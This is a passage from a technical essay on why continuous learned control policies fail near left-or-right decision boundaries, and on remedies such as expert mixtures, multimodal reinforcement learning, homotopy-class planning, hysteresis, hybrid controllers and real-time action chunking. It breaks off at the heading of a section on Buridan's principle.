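Tang and Hauser's simplest task was to swing a pendulum upright with a motor of limited torque. The best trajectory may end at any of three upright angles, which differ by full turns. Near starting states where the best final angle changes from one to another, a single network predicted an angle between the two, at which the pendulum is not upright. Tang and Hauser counted a run as a success if the pendulum was close to upright and nearly at rest after five further seconds of stabilising control.

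| Model | Prediction error | Successes in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.046 | 717 |
| Experts, 3 clusters by final angle | 0.030 | 998 |
| Experts, 3 automatic clusters | 0.039 | 970 |
| Experts, 4 automatic clusters | 0.029 | 1,000 |
| Experts, 10 automatic clusters | 0.051 | 1,000 |
| Experts and classifier trained jointly from random weights | 0.035 | 829 |

The three experts and their classifier have about 5,200 parameters in total, compared with about 23,500 for the single network, so their advantage did not come from size.

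The results also support the claim that wrong choices near the boundary do little harm. The classifier for the final angle was right on 97.2% of test examples. At that rate, it would choose the wrong cluster in about 28 of the 1,000 runs, but only 2 runs failed. Tang and Hauser explain that the pendulum still swings upright after a wrong choice, but by a slightly less efficient route.

In a second task, a simulated car had to stop at a given point facing a given direction. The clusters separated trajectories by final angle and by whether the car drove forwards or backwards. The single network succeeded in 6,729 of 10,000 runs and the experts in 9,975. The classifier's accuracy of 98.7% suggests that it chose wrongly in about 130 runs, but only 25 failed.

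A quadcopter in open space served as an unintended experimental control. Both designs succeeded in all 1,000 runs with almost the same prediction error, so splitting the data did not help where a single network already fitted it well.

Tang and Hauser then placed a ball of radius 1 to 5 in the quadcopter's way. For each flight, they recorded the smallest distance to the ball's surface, counting distances inside the ball as negative. The average was −0.315 for the single network, −0.043 for the experts, and −0.167 for the experts trained on automatic clusters. The classifier for the automatic clusters was more accurate (96.4% against 88.9%), but the experts on those clusters had more than twice the prediction error, probably because some of the clusters still contained jumps. Classifier accuracy is therefore a poor guide to safety when some classification errors are harmless but an expert's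 averaging is harmful.

Even the better experts often grazed the ball. The optimal path around an obstacle usually touches its surface, so any inward error causes a collision, even when the policy has chosen the correct side. Tang and Hauser recommend enlarging the obstacle in the model or adding local collision avoidance to the controller that follows the path. A margin slightly above 0.043 would be enough for the average flight but not for the worst ones.

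### Why joint training lowered the error and raised the failures

Engineers often train the parts of such a model separately and then adjust them together to minimise the overall prediction error. Tang and Hauser tried this on the pendulum, starting from the model that had succeeded 998 times.

| Further training | Prediction error | Successes in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030 | 998 |
| One expert selected | 0.027 | 941 |
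| Experts blended, ε = 1 | 0.028 | 896 |
| Experts blended, ε = 0.1 | 0.026 | 969 |

Both the error and the number of successes fell every time because the classifier is imperfect. During joint training, it assigns some examples to the wrong cluster and so sends them to the wrong expert, which then moves towards the average of the two clusters.

In the drone example, suppose the recorded flight went left in 30% of the starts near the centre line that the classifier sends right. The expert for the right-hand side aims at +1 m, so its mean squared error on these starts is 0.3 × 2² = 1.2. Joint training lowers the error to 0.84 by moving the aim point to +0.4 m, which makes all of these previously safe flights hit the tree. The loss Tang and Hauser used, which grows more slowly for large errors, would move the aim point only to about +0.57 m, but that is still too close to the tree.

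With blended experts, the classifier also keeps learning, but the output is an average of the experts' outputs. The success rate was higher with ε = 0.1 than with ε = 1, as expected if blending caused the failures.

Prediction error was also a poor measure of how well the other models performed. The ten-cluster model never failed, although its error was higher than that of the single network, which failed in 283 runs. Tang and Hauser therefore recommend judging such models by running them.

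### Learning the options by reinforcement

Tang and Hauser needed a large set of optimal trajectories. Zou and colleagues, whose theorems show when a continuous policy must fail, also propose MUPO (multimodal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that finds the options by trial and error. Its network outputs two Gaussian curves over actions, each with a *gate probability*. During training, the policy samples actions from this mixture. When it drives, it takes the action at the centre of the curve with the higher gate probability.

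The algorithm subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the vehicle breaks a safety constraint. Two other features encourage it to keep both options.

Spectral normalisation limits a network's steepness by rescaling its weight matrices. Without a limit, one Gaussian curve could learn a steep ramp from left to right and leave the other unused. Zou and colleagues set the limit on the Lipschitz constant to 1. If this limit applied to the drone's aim point, measured in metres, a single curve would have an unsafe band at least 1.2 m wide, and collisions there would push training strongly towards using the second curve. The limit would be dangerous for a single continuous policy, but it is useful here because the jump comes from selecting between curves.

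The other is the way the algorithm compares the policy with its target. At each state, the target distribution gives an action u a probability proportional to exp(Q(u)/α), where Q is the estimated future reward and α controls how much the policy explores. If left and right are equally good, the target has two peaks. The standard comparison in this family of algorithms, the *reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average of

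log(policy probability / target probability)

over actions that the policy itself samples. A policy that always goes right never samples an action on the left, so it receives no sign that a second peak exists. The *forward* divergence averages log(target probability / policy probability) over actions drawn from the target. Half of these lie on the left, where the policy assigns almost no probability, so the divergence is very large until one of the curves moves there.

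The forward divergence is harder to compute because it needs samples from the target. It would also be dangerous with a single Gaussian, which would spread over both peaks with its centre in the gap. MUPO adds the two divergences and reduces the weight of the forward one from 1 to 0 during training, so the policy first covers both options and then refines them.

Zou and colleagues compared MUPO with SAC and DSAC, which trained continuous policies, on two simulated driving tasks. In the "Bypass" task, the car must drive round a stationary obstacle and return to its line. In the "Encounter" task, another vehicle approaches from the left at constant speed, and the car must pass ahead of it or yield.

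In the ordinary evaluation, with a limited number of random starts, MUPO and DSAC both appeared to satisfy the constraints and earned about the same reward, which was more than SAC earned. Zou and colleagues found a difference when they varied the starting position in small steps. Near the switching boundary, MUPO's command jumped, while the continuous policies steered almost straight ahead in Bypass and chose an acceleration between speeding up and braking in Encounter.

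They also ran the Bypass task from starting positions of +0.01, 0 and −0.01 m. MUPO committed clearly to one side even with these tiny differences. DSAC's command changed gradually across the three starts, and it broke the constraint near the centre. These runs confirm the mechanism at one boundary in one scene, but they do not measure how often either policy fails in varied traffic.

The real-world trial used a warehouse robot that drove at 0.3 m/s towards a square obstacle. With the continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started from the sides but hit it when it started from the centre. With MUPO, it avoided the obstacle from every start tried. Zou and colleagues give no number of runs and no failure rate. One collision shows that the failure can happen outside a simulator, but a few successes are weak evidence that MUPO is safe. Ten runs without a collision would still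 be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate as high as 26%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 collision-free runs.

### Finding the options

MUPO's two curves suit a scene with two options, but other methods must determine the number of options. Tang and Hauser relied partly on their knowledge of each task to do this. They clustered pendulum and car trajectories by their final angle, and quadcopter paths by the direction in which the ball pushes the best path away. The optimiser supplies this direction as the gradient of the *active constraint*, the safety condition that the path only just meets. Grouping the paths by the signs of the gradient's three components gives eight clusters.

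The automatic alternative, *k-means*, groups trajectories by distance after the user chooses the number of clusters. With three clusters on the pendulum, one cluster mixed two families of trajectories, and 30 runs failed. With ten clusters, no runs failed, but each expert had less data and the prediction error rose. Using too few clusters is more dangerous than using too many, because an expert that covers two options averages them.

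*Memory Clustering using Persistent Homology for Multimodality- and Discontinuity-Sensitive Learning* (Merkt, Ivan and colleagues, 2020) computes the number of clusters from the shape of the data. *Persistent homology* records which holes in a set of points survive as points further and further apart are connected. For example, many recorded flights round the tree might have the same start and end, with half passing on each side. Connecting only nearby points turns the flights on each side into a solid bundle, and the two bundles form a loop around the trunk. The loop disappears only when the connections are long enough to bridge the space between the bundles. Small accidental loops within a bundle disappear much sooner.

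Merkt and colleagues rank the loops by how long they persist. They count from the longest-lasting loop down and stop at a loop that persists less than 80% as long as the one before it, or for less than a minimum distance. The number of clusters is the number of counted loops plus one. They then assign each trajectory to a cluster according to its distance from the other trajectories.

They tested this on a simulated quadrotor flying through three crossed cylinders. From 5,535 trajectories, the method found five holes and therefore six clusters. The learned predictions served only as first guesses for an optimiser, which has to start near a good path to find one.

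| First guess | Optimiser succeeded (500 starts) |
|---|---|
| Hovering at the start | 2.4% |
| Single network | 17.2% |
| Average of similar recorded trajectories | 26.4% |
| Classifier and six experts | 99.8% |

The single network and the experts had nearly the same number of parameters, about 250,000. The experts' success shows that the optimiser could reach a solution from their guesses, but the guesses themselves may have contained collisions.

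Counting holes does not always give the number of options. Two trees, one behind the other, make two holes in the plane, but a drone can pass each tree on either side, which gives four routes. If the method compared only positions, it would create three clusters, and at least one would mix two routes. The 80% rule can also miss a narrow post beside a wide pillar, because the loop round the post disappears much earlier than the loop round the pillar.

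Merkt and colleagues also note that if the recorded trajectories are sparse, their method may overlook a small obstacle and produce a guess that passes through it. It can also miss a thin obstacle that lies between two recorded points of a path. They did not look for enclosed volumes, such as the space taken up by a ball, because that would require far more trajectories. Their obstacles never moved, so the set of options was the same in every flight.

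### Options as valleys in a learned score

Energy-based policies, such as the one by Florence and colleagues, learn an energy for each action, and the robot takes the action with the lowest energy. Each way past the tree is a valley in this energy, so the policy does not need a list of options.

*Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies* (2022) describes how to train such a policy from demonstrations. The energy E(x, a) defines a probability proportional to exp(−E(x, a)), and training makes the recorded actions probable. Since the total over all possible actions is hard to compute, training compares each recorded action a with a set of sampled alternatives ã₁, …, ã_M and minimises

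−log [ e^(−E(x, a)) / (e^(−E(x, a)) + Σₘ e^(−E(x, ãₘ))) ].

Training lowers the energy of recorded actions and raises that of the alternatives. The drone that first sees the tree 3 m ahead must turn by more than 11.3 degrees to either side. If the alternatives are spread evenly between −30 and +30 degrees, 38% of them fall in the unsafe gap, so training repeatedly raises the energy there. If half the pilots turn each way, the two energy minima are equally low, and the policy can pick either without averaging them.

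The difficulty is now finding the lowest point. *Towards Improving Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via MCMC Methods* (2024) lists two ways to do this, sampling many actions or following the gradient downhill. Ten evenly spaced values cover a single steering angle fairly well, but a robot arm with seven joints needs ten million combinations for the same spacing. A gradient search may stop in the shallower of two valleys, which does little harm when both are safe. If training has left a false valley inside the gap, the search may also stop there, which is as dangerous as blending.

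These valleys also reflect what demonstrators did rather than how good each option is. If most pilots turn right out of habit, the boundary lies where left and right turns are equally common in the data. A wrong choice near that boundary may have worse consequences than one near the boundary of an optimal policy.

### When the options change

A policy with a fixed set of experts can fail when the scene changes. Suppose a second tree stands 1.5 m to the right of the first and needs the same 0.6 m of clearance. To fly between the trees, the drone must pass 0.6 to 0.9 m to the right of the first. The expert that learned to aim for +1 m now hits the second tree, and the policy has no expert for the new option of passing to the right of both trees.

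Several planners avoid this by listing the options again in each planning cycle. They group paths into *homotopy classes*. Two paths with the same endpoints belong to the same class if one can be deformed into the other without crossing an obstacle. In the plane, M obstacles allow up to 2^M classes, not counting paths that circle an obstacle.

de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2024), in *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments*, treat time as an extra dimension, so passing ahead of a walking pedestrian and passing behind are different classes. Their planner searches for a few rough paths in different classes, improves each with its own optimiser, and executes the cheapest. A different starting guess for each optimiser is not enough to keep the options apart. In one example with a single obstacle, two optimisers began on opposite sides, but both ended on the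 same side when the robot had a strong preference for its reference path. The planner therefore adds constraints that hold each path on its own side.

Planners from 2025 and 2026 use the same idea in other settings. *Follow Everything* (2025), a system for robots that follow a moving leader, generates clockwise and anticlockwise detours round each obstacle, removes those that duplicate another's class, and optimises the rest in parallel. *TopAY* (2025) searches for base paths in different classes for a wheeled robot with an arm, and uses each as a first guess for the whole robot's motion. *FORTE* (2026), which estimates where moving obstacles will be, keeps one path per class before it evaluates risk. To tell classes apart, it draws two opposite rays from sampled points in the obstacles. If the rays from a point meet different paths first, the obstacle lies between those paths.

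The most detailed recent measurements come from ship simulations. In *Multimodal Trajectory Planning for Surface Vehicles using Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Functions*, Lee (2026) simulated a 320 m vessel that must pass other ships and fixed obstacles on one side or the other. The planner considers both sides for the four nearest, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and uses a preset side for each of the next two. It optimises a trajectory for each combination and follows the one with the lowest objective value, switching only if another's value is lower by a set margin.

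Lee compared this planner with two others. One presets the passing side for all six according to their bearing, and the other only enforces a minimum distance and lets the optimiser choose the side. The table shows the share of 100 voyages that the vessel completed in time without entering the safety zone of another ship or an obstacle.

| Traffic | Distance only | Preset sides | Cheapest of 16 |
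|---|---|---|---|
| 8 moving ships, 3 fixed obstacles | 40% | 76% | 99% |
| 12 moving ships, 4 fixed obstacles | 31% | 77% | 97% |
| 16 moving ships, 5 fixed obstacles | 20% | 65% | 86% |

The failures also differed in severity. When the vessel entered a safety zone, which had a radius of about 1 km, the median depth of entry was 44 m with the lowest-cost of the 16 combinations and 605 m with preset sides. At one moment in the densest traffic, the preset combination had 221 times the cost of the best one because it sent the vessel towards a fixed obstacle and an oncoming ship. A wrong choice adds little cost only when the options are nearly tied, and a rule that treats each ship separately can choose wrongly even when they are far from tied.

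The simulation favours this kind of planning because the other ships never change course and Lee assumes that the planner knows the exact position and speed of every nearby ship. Solving all 16 problems in parallel took 1.35 ms on a desktop computer, so computing time was not an obstacle. But each additional ship doubles the number of combinations, so the planner must leave some ships out of the full comparison.

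Options also disappear while the vessel is under way. In one of Lee's examples, the optimal path runs between two fixed obstacles. When a ship approaching head-on replaces one of them, that path is no longer available, and the planner commits early to passing the ship and the remaining obstacle on the same side. In the three voyages that Lee details, the planner changed its combination 8, 17 and 26 times as different ships came near. De Groot and colleagues warn that frequent changes of class can lead to a collision even if the robot follows the optimal path at every moment.

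## Sensor noise at the boundary and the use of memory

A policy that can jump between left and right may still fly the drone into the tree by switching too often. Suppose the drone measures its position repeatedly, and after each measurement the policy commands it to move sideways at a third of a metre per second towards the side it appears to be on. Near the centre line, sensor errors can make the drone appear to be on one side and then the other. The commands then cancel, and the drone zigzags into the trunk. Control engineers call this rapid switching *chattering*.

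*Hysteresis-Based RL* (De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) describes the same failure in a vehicle that has learned to steer left on one side of a line and right on the other. Its policy is *memoryless*, meaning that the command depends only on the current reading and not on the choice the vehicle made a moment earlier.

### How much noise is enough

A steady error does little harm. If the sensor always reads 5 cm too far to the left, the switching boundary moves by 5 cm, but the drone still commits to one side. Errors can hold the drone on the line only if they keep changing sign.

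Independent random errors rarely do this for long. Suppose each error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and +10 cm. A drone y metres from the centre line, with y below 0.1, then moves outwards more often than inwards, at an average outward speed of 3.3y metres per second. Averaged over the errors, the jump becomes a ramp again. But the individual errors still push the drone off the line. With ten readings per second, it takes about half a second on average to get 10 cm away, beyond which every reading shows the correct side.

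The drone needs 1.8 seconds to move 0.6 m sideways, so it can lose up to 1.2 of its 3 seconds and still avoid a collision. With ten readings per second, fewer than 1% of flights that start exactly on the centre line end in a collision. With 100 readings per second, about 4% do, because many small moves cancel more completely than a few large ones.

Errors that depend on the drone's position are much more dangerous. At ten readings per second, the drone moves 3.3 cm between readings, and errors of 1.7 cm, slightly more than half that distance, can trap it. Whenever the drone is to the right, the sensor shows it on the left, and vice versa. At 100 readings per second, errors of 1.7 mm are enough, and the error needed to trap the drone shrinks to zero as the readings become continuous.

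### Why memoryless policies have no safety margin

Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues (2006), in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance*, prove this for general systems whose state x changes at the rate f(x), where f combines the physics and the policy. Their theorem has two main conditions:

- The rate f(x) stays bounded near every state. At least one trajectory starts from each state, and every trajectory can continue forever.
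- The allowed states divide into regions, such as "passes on the left" and "passes on the right". Arbitrarily close to every point on the boundary, there is one start from which the system stays in the first region for a while and another from which it stays in the second.

The function f need not be continuous, so the theorem covers policies that jump. For any ε > 0 and any start within ε of the boundary, there is a measurement error that never exceeds ε and keeps the system within ε of the boundary. This holds for as long as the system stays in a chosen bounded region whose points are all more than 2ε from any forbidden state. In front of an obstacle, the region can be the area that the vehicle must leave to avoid a crash.

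To see why, suppose the vehicle is in the left region, close to the boundary. We choose an error that makes it appear to be at a nearby point on the right, from which a vehicle with a perfect sensor would stay on the right for a while. As long as the error stays constant, the real vehicle moves as that vehicle would. The boundary runs between its real position on the left and its apparent position on the right, which are at most ε apart, so the real vehicle is within ε of the boundary. When the real vehicle crosses to the right, or its apparent position is about to leave the right region, we choose a new error in the same way.

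In this version, the error shifts the input to both the physics and the policy. Sanfelice and colleagues note that the result also holds for systems where only the policy receives the wrong position, provided the physics is Lipschitz.

The theorem shows that a harmful error signal exists, but it does not show that ordinary sensor noise is likely to resemble it. In the drone example, random errors of 10 cm caused few collisions. The result matters most for errors that depend on position, whether they come from a camera that is inaccurate from certain views or from an attacker.

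*Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance* (Murillo-González and Poveda, 2022) applies the result to a vehicle that uses a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. More training data can reduce the network's error but cannot guarantee that it is zero, and any remaining error can be enough to hold a memoryless vehicle near the boundary.

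Mayhew and Teel (2011) prove a related limit in *On the topological structure of attraction basins for differential inclusions*. A *differential inclusion* allows several velocities at the same state. At the drone's centre line, these can include left, right and every blend of the two, which is one way to represent chattering. Mayhew and Teel show that if a differential inclusion meets certain regularity conditions and makes a closed, bounded set globally asymptotically stable, some smooth system does the same for that set. Milnor's theorem rules out such a smooth system around an obstacle, so it also rules out a discontinuous memoryless policy that robustly reaches the goal from every starting point.

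### Keeping the chosen side

The drone can avoid chattering if it remembers its choice and changes it only on clear evidence. This is *hysteresis*. Suppose the sensor error is at most 0.1 m in either direction. The drone follows three rules:

1. Choose the side that the first reading shows.
2. If the current choice is "right", change to "left" only when a reading is below −0.2 m.
3. If the current choice is "left", change to "right" only when a reading is above +0.2 m.

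In still air, this drone never changes its choice. If the first reading shows "right", the true position is no further left than −0.1 m. The drone then moves right, so no later reading can fall below −0.2 m.

A gust may carry the drone across the line and cause its command to change. This happens when a reading falls below −0.2 m, which means the true position is below −0.1 m. For the command to change back, a reading must rise above +0.2 m, which means the true position is above +0.1 m. The drone must therefore travel at least 20 cm between the two changes, against the push of its new command. Even if gusts can move it at 0.8 m/s, this takes at least a quarter of a second.

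With a margin m and a maximum error e, the distance between opposite changes is at least 2(m − e), so the margin must be larger than the maximum error. A margin of exactly 0.1 m, equal to the maximum error, would reduce this minimum to zero, and the drone could chatter again.

The drawback of memory is that the drone responds more slowly when the obstacle moves. Suppose the obstacle is a cart instead of a tree, and it starts driving to the right at 0.4 m/s just after the drone has chosen to pass it on the right. The drone moves right at only 0.33 m/s, so it gradually falls behind. After 3 seconds, it is 0.2 m to the left of the cart's centre. The rule would first let it change sides at this point, but this is also where it hits the cart. With accurate readings, a drone without memory would turn left almost immediately and be clear of the cart in less than a second.

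A wider margin tolerates more noise but makes this delay longer. One remedy is to predict where the obstacle will be and apply the margin to the predicted cost of each option. Lee's ship planner applies such a margin to its combinations of passing sides. The drone also needs to ignore the margin when its current choice becomes impossible, because the other side could become impossible too while it waits for a reading beyond the margin.

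### Hysteresis added to reinforcement learning

De Priester and colleagues showed the failure in two small simulations in 2022. In one, a point moved around a circle of radius 1 and had to reach (1, 0) from any start. A policy trained with PPO, a learning algorithm that trains policies directly, pushed the point clockwise from the upper half of the circle and anticlockwise from the lower half. With measurement noise of magnitude 0.1, the point reached the goal from two starts that were away from the side opposite the goal. From a third start, at (−1, 0), it was still stuck near where it began after 4 seconds.

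In the other simulation, a vehicle drove forwards at constant speed towards an obstacle and chose among five sideways speeds. The algorithm was DQN, which estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate, so its output could jump. The noise was again 0.1. The vehicle passed the obstacle on the left when it started from y = 0.15 and on the right when it started from y = −0.15, but it crashed when it started from y = 0.

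Their method turns such a policy into two policies and a switching rule:

1. Train an ordinary policy on all states.
2. Find the points from which nearby trajectories go opposite ways, and divide the states into two regions there.
3. Extend each region across the boundary by running its trajectories backwards in time.
4. Train a separate policy on each extended region, starting from the original network.
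5. In use, keep the current policy until the measured state leaves that policy's region.

On the circle, running the motion backwards for 0.5 seconds extended each region by about 23 degrees. The two regions therefore overlapped by 47 degrees, and inside the overlap the point kept moving in its current direction. Each network learned only one direction, so neither had to represent the jump. De Priester and colleagues expect the second round of training to be no more demanding than the first, because it starts from a trained network and its task is simpler.

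They tested five starts in each task, with both possible initial values of the memory. With the same noise signals as before, the new controllers left the critical points and reached the goal, including from the starts where PPO got stuck and DQN crashed. At two of the starts near the boundary, the memory's initial value determined which way the system went. These tests demonstrate the mechanism, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate.

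The paper's condition for robustness also seems too weak, because it requires only that the overlap be wider than the magnitude of the noise. If the error can be 0.1 in either direction, two readings at the same position can differ by 0.2, so the overlap must be wider than 0.2 to rule out chattering. The test starts in the obstacle task show only that the overlap was at least 0.11. An overlap of 0.11 satisfies the paper's condition, but some sequences of errors could still cause chattering.

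Ji, Bamdad and Cruz (2025), in *SWIFT-Nav*, used memory in a more complete drone system. Their drone normally flies along a straight line to the goal, and a learned policy takes over near obstacles. Three rules prevent rapid switching between these modes:

- The thresholds for entering and leaving a mode differ, which gives hysteresis.
- The reason for a change must persist for several consecutive steps, a rule that engineers call *debounce*.
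- After each change, the drone must stay in the new mode for a minimum *dwell time*.

Debounce filters out isolated errors. If readings on the centre line are independent and equally likely to show either side, the chance that five given readings in a row all show the other side is 1 in 32. But debounce doesn't protect against an error that lasts for five readings. A dwell time limits the rate of switching regardless of the pattern of errors. With a dwell time of half a second, our drone could change sides at most twice per second, but it also couldn't correct a bad choice until the half second had passed.

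Ji and colleagues trained the system with and without all three rules in a simulation with dense obstacles. With the rules, the total reward rose during training and then settled. Without them, both the reward and the length of the flights fell and fluctuated strongly. They ran each version with only one random seed and did not test on a real drone, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The reward also includes points for leaving the obstacle mode safely, so it does not measure collisions alone. Their rules govern when the learned policy takes over, not whether it passes an obstacle on the left or the right.

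### Controllers with a proof

Control engineers use *hybrid* controllers, which combine continuous motion with a memory that changes in jumps. The memory has to jump because Belabbas and Ko's theorem also applies to controllers whose memory changes smoothly.

Sanfelice and colleagues give each option q a function V_q(x) that decreases while the vehicle follows that option. The controller may drop the current option only when

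V_q(x) ≥ (μ − λ) × the smallest value among all options,

and it must do so once V_q exceeds μ times that smallest value. The constants satisfy μ − λ > 1. In their example, a robot arm carries objects to one of two destinations at −1 and +1, with μ = 2 and λ = 0.7. Each V is proportional to the squared distance from its destination. An arm on the line between the destinations that is heading for −1 may change its target only when it is at least 0.07 beyond the midpoint, and must change by 0.17.

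They prove that the arm then tolerates some noise. For any desired accuracy and any bounded set of starts, there is a positive noise limit below which every trajectory ends up within that accuracy of the target. A memoryless policy has no such limit. The theorem does not give the limit's size, so an engineer still has to calculate or measure it for a particular machine.

We can also bound the number of switches. In *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance*, a switch occurs only when it lowers V by at least a fixed amount δ, and V never rises between switches. If V starts at 10 and δ is 1, there can be at most ten switches, as long as the measurements are exact. The controller also smooths the command after a switch, so the motors' input doesn't jump when the memory does.

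For obstacle avoidance, *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* provides a controller with two kinds of mode. In the *stabilisation mode*, the vehicle heads straight for the goal. In the *avoidance mode*, it slides around the nearby obstacle towards an auxiliary point, and the memory records which of two such points it is using. The regions where the modes apply overlap, so the vehicle cannot switch infinitely often in a finite time. The paper proves that the vehicle never enters an obstacle and reaches the goal from every free starting position, under these assumptions:

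- The vehicle is a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity.
- It moves in at least two dimensions.
- Every obstacle is an ellipsoid, which may be very flat.
- The obstacles do not overlap, and the goal lies outside all of them.

Two trees can meet these assumptions if an ellipse fits around each trunk without touching the other. A U-shaped wall doesn't meet them, because any ellipse around it also covers the free space inside. *N-dimensional Convex Obstacle Avoidance using Hybrid Feedback Control* (2024) extends the approach to convex obstacles of other shapes. The assumption that the vehicle moves at exactly the commanded velocity is the larger problem for our drone. Such a vehicle can stop or reverse instantly, whereas the drone keeps flying forwards at 5 m/s.

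Murillo-González and Poveda combine hysteresis with the camera network. They consider a single obstacle that fits inside a circle of radius ρ, with the goal more than about 2.8ρ from the circle's centre. They prove that enough training data can produce a network accurate enough for the vehicle to avoid the obstacle and come as close to the goal as desired. The proof requires the network's error to change gradually with position and does not show that any particular trained network is accurate enough.

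In their simulations, one robot used the learned network to follow another around an obstacle. It succeeded from two starts, even though its camera failed to deliver half of the images and the position measurements were noisy. They also argue that the guarantee extends to slow-moving targets, which is a weaker claim than one about moving obstacles.

### Deliberate noise instead of memory

A more recent proposal does without memory. Elamvazhuthi (2026), in *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds*, adds random motion to a smooth policy so that a robot can escape from places where it would otherwise get stuck. If g is the goal, the robot's position X changes by

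dX = −α(X − g) dt + σ‖X − g‖² dW + reflection.

The first term pulls the robot towards the goal. The second adds random motion dW, which is strong far from the goal and disappears at the goal. The third turns the robot back whenever it touches an obstacle or an outer wall.

Elamvazhuthi proves that for a suitable α, the robot converges to the goal with probability 1 from every start in a bounded, connected space with smooth boundaries. A robot that starts close enough to the goal is also very likely to stay close, because the pull outweighs the noise there. Farther away, the noise keeps the robot moving, so its expected time to reach any small neighbourhood of the goal is finite. The topological theorems do not rule this out, because they apply to systems in which each start leads to a single trajectory.

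This guarantee doesn't limit how long escape takes. A robot with a 10% chance of escaping a trap each second would eventually escape with probability 1, but it would have a 73% chance of still being trapped after 3 seconds. In Elamvazhuthi's simulations, robots spent a long time near a non-convex obstacle before they escaped, and he advises caution about the result for this reason. More noise helped to some degree.

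The reflection term also treats contact with the obstacle as harmless. That may suit a slow robot that can touch a wall and turn back, but a drone that touches the tree at 5 m/s has already crashed. The method also assumes that the robot knows its exact position, so the proof does not cover sensor noise. Hysteresis suits the drone better because it needs no contact with the obstacle and its margin can be set from the size of the sensor error.

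### Action sequences that contradict each other

Many recent robot policies output a short sequence of actions, or *action chunk*, instead of a single command. The robot executes part of the sequence, and then the policy generates a new one. Each sequence may be smooth and safe by itself, but two successive sequences can be inconsistent with each other.

Suppose the drone approaches a horizontal beam and a generative policy samples a sequence that passes over it. Before the drone has climbed far, the policy samples a new sequence that passes under it. The drone starts to descend, and the next sample may send it up again. The random sampling produces this disagreement even without sensor error. If each sample is independent and both routes are equally likely, three successive sequences agree only one time in four.

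Longer sequences reduce this problem. After a long climb, the drone is clearly above the middle of the beam, and a well-trained policy should favour going over. But the drone reacts more slowly, because it does not use new observations until it samples the next sequence. Frequent replanning makes it react faster, but it then samples more sequences while it is still near the fork.

*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes several remedies. *Temporal ensembling* averages the overlapping parts of successive sequences. This smooths small differences, but if one sequence climbs and the other descends at the same rate, the result is level flight into the beam. *Bidirectional decoding* samples several candidate sequences and selects one instead of averaging them.

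*Real-time chunking*, introduced in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), makes each new sequence continue the old one. It treats the task like filling in the missing part of a picture:

1. While the robot executes the current sequence, a background program starts to compute the next one.
2. The program uses recent computing times to predict how many more actions the robot will execute before the new sequence is ready.
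3. It generates a new sequence that matches the old one over those actions. A "soft mask" also pulls the following actions towards the old sequence without fixing them.
4. The robot switches to the new sequence when it is ready.

The old sequence therefore serves as memory. If the drone has begun to climb, the next sequence must begin with the same climb, so it is more likely to continue over the beam.

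The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that π₀, a flow-matching robot policy that takes images and language instructions, produces sequences of 50 actions to be executed at 50 per second. Executing a full sequence therefore takes 1,000 ms, while computing one typically takes 50 to 70 ms. The review gives this computation time as the limit on reaction time with real-time chunking. At 5 m/s, a drone travels 5 m in 1,000 ms and 0.3 m in 60 ms.

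The robot can react more slowly than that, because the user of real-time chunking sets a minimum number of actions to execute from each sequence. If the minimum is 10, the robot starts a new sequence at most once every 200 ms, even if the computation takes 60 ms. These times measure how soon the robot can respond, but not how often it changes its decision in front of an obstacle.

The corrections in step 3 need extra computation, and *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* points out that the added delay can reduce performance. Its method trains the policy to handle delays and adds no computation when the robot acts. The paper reports better results than earlier methods and notes that engineers can combine the two approaches.

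Real-time chunking has no counterpart to the drone's 0.2 m margin. The pull towards the old sequence makes a reversal less likely, but no theorem rules one out. Like a wide margin, a strong pull may also keep the drone climbing towards a beam that has started to rise.

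## Deciding in time and stopping when undecided

A drone with hysteresis keeps to its chosen side, but it still has to choose one before it reaches the tree. Lamport argues that no machine can be guaranteed to decide in time. According to his *Buridan's principle*, if a discrete decision, such as left or right, depends on a continuous range of inputs, there is no fixed time within which it will always be made. The principle assumes only that the later state of the machine, animal or person depends continuously on the earlier one.

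### The donkey and the railway crossing

The name comes from a puzzle usually linked to the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan. A hungry donkey stands midway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either.

To prove this, let the bales be at positions 0 and 1, and let Aₜ(x) be the donkey's position at time t if it starts at x. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1. Because Aₜ(x) is continuous in x, it takes every value between 0 and 1, so from some starting points the donkey is still between the bales at time t. As with the drone's failures, these points fill an interval of positive length. The argument works for any t, including one long enough for the donkey to starve. If the donkey prefers the right-hand bale, the interval lies further to the left.

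The railway crossing is a more dangerous case. A driver stops at an unguarded crossing and drives on when it seems safe. Suppose the train reaches the crossing at time 0. A driver who reaches the stop sign long before then will be across the track at time 0, and one who reaches it afterwards will still be on the near side. By continuity, a driver who reaches the sign at some time in between will be in the middle of the track at time 0. Because the track has width, a range of the driver's arrival times leads to a collision.

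Lamport expects such a driver to start, hesitate, and perhaps switch several times between brake and accelerator. A crossing gate makes the accident less likely but cannot rule it out, because the gate may come down on a hesitating driver's car and slow it on the track.

Nobody knows whether this kind of indecision causes real accidents. Lamport leaves the question open in his paper, noting that investigators are unlikely to find a cause they have never considered. In a later note on the paper's history, he says he suspects that people do drive into telephone poles because they cannot choose a side in time, but he offers no accident data. In 2022 the principle also entered the philosophical debate about responsibility. If people can't guarantee that they will decide in time, some failures to act may be unavoidable, which could make it harder to blame people for omissions than for actions.

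### Why the usual escapes fail

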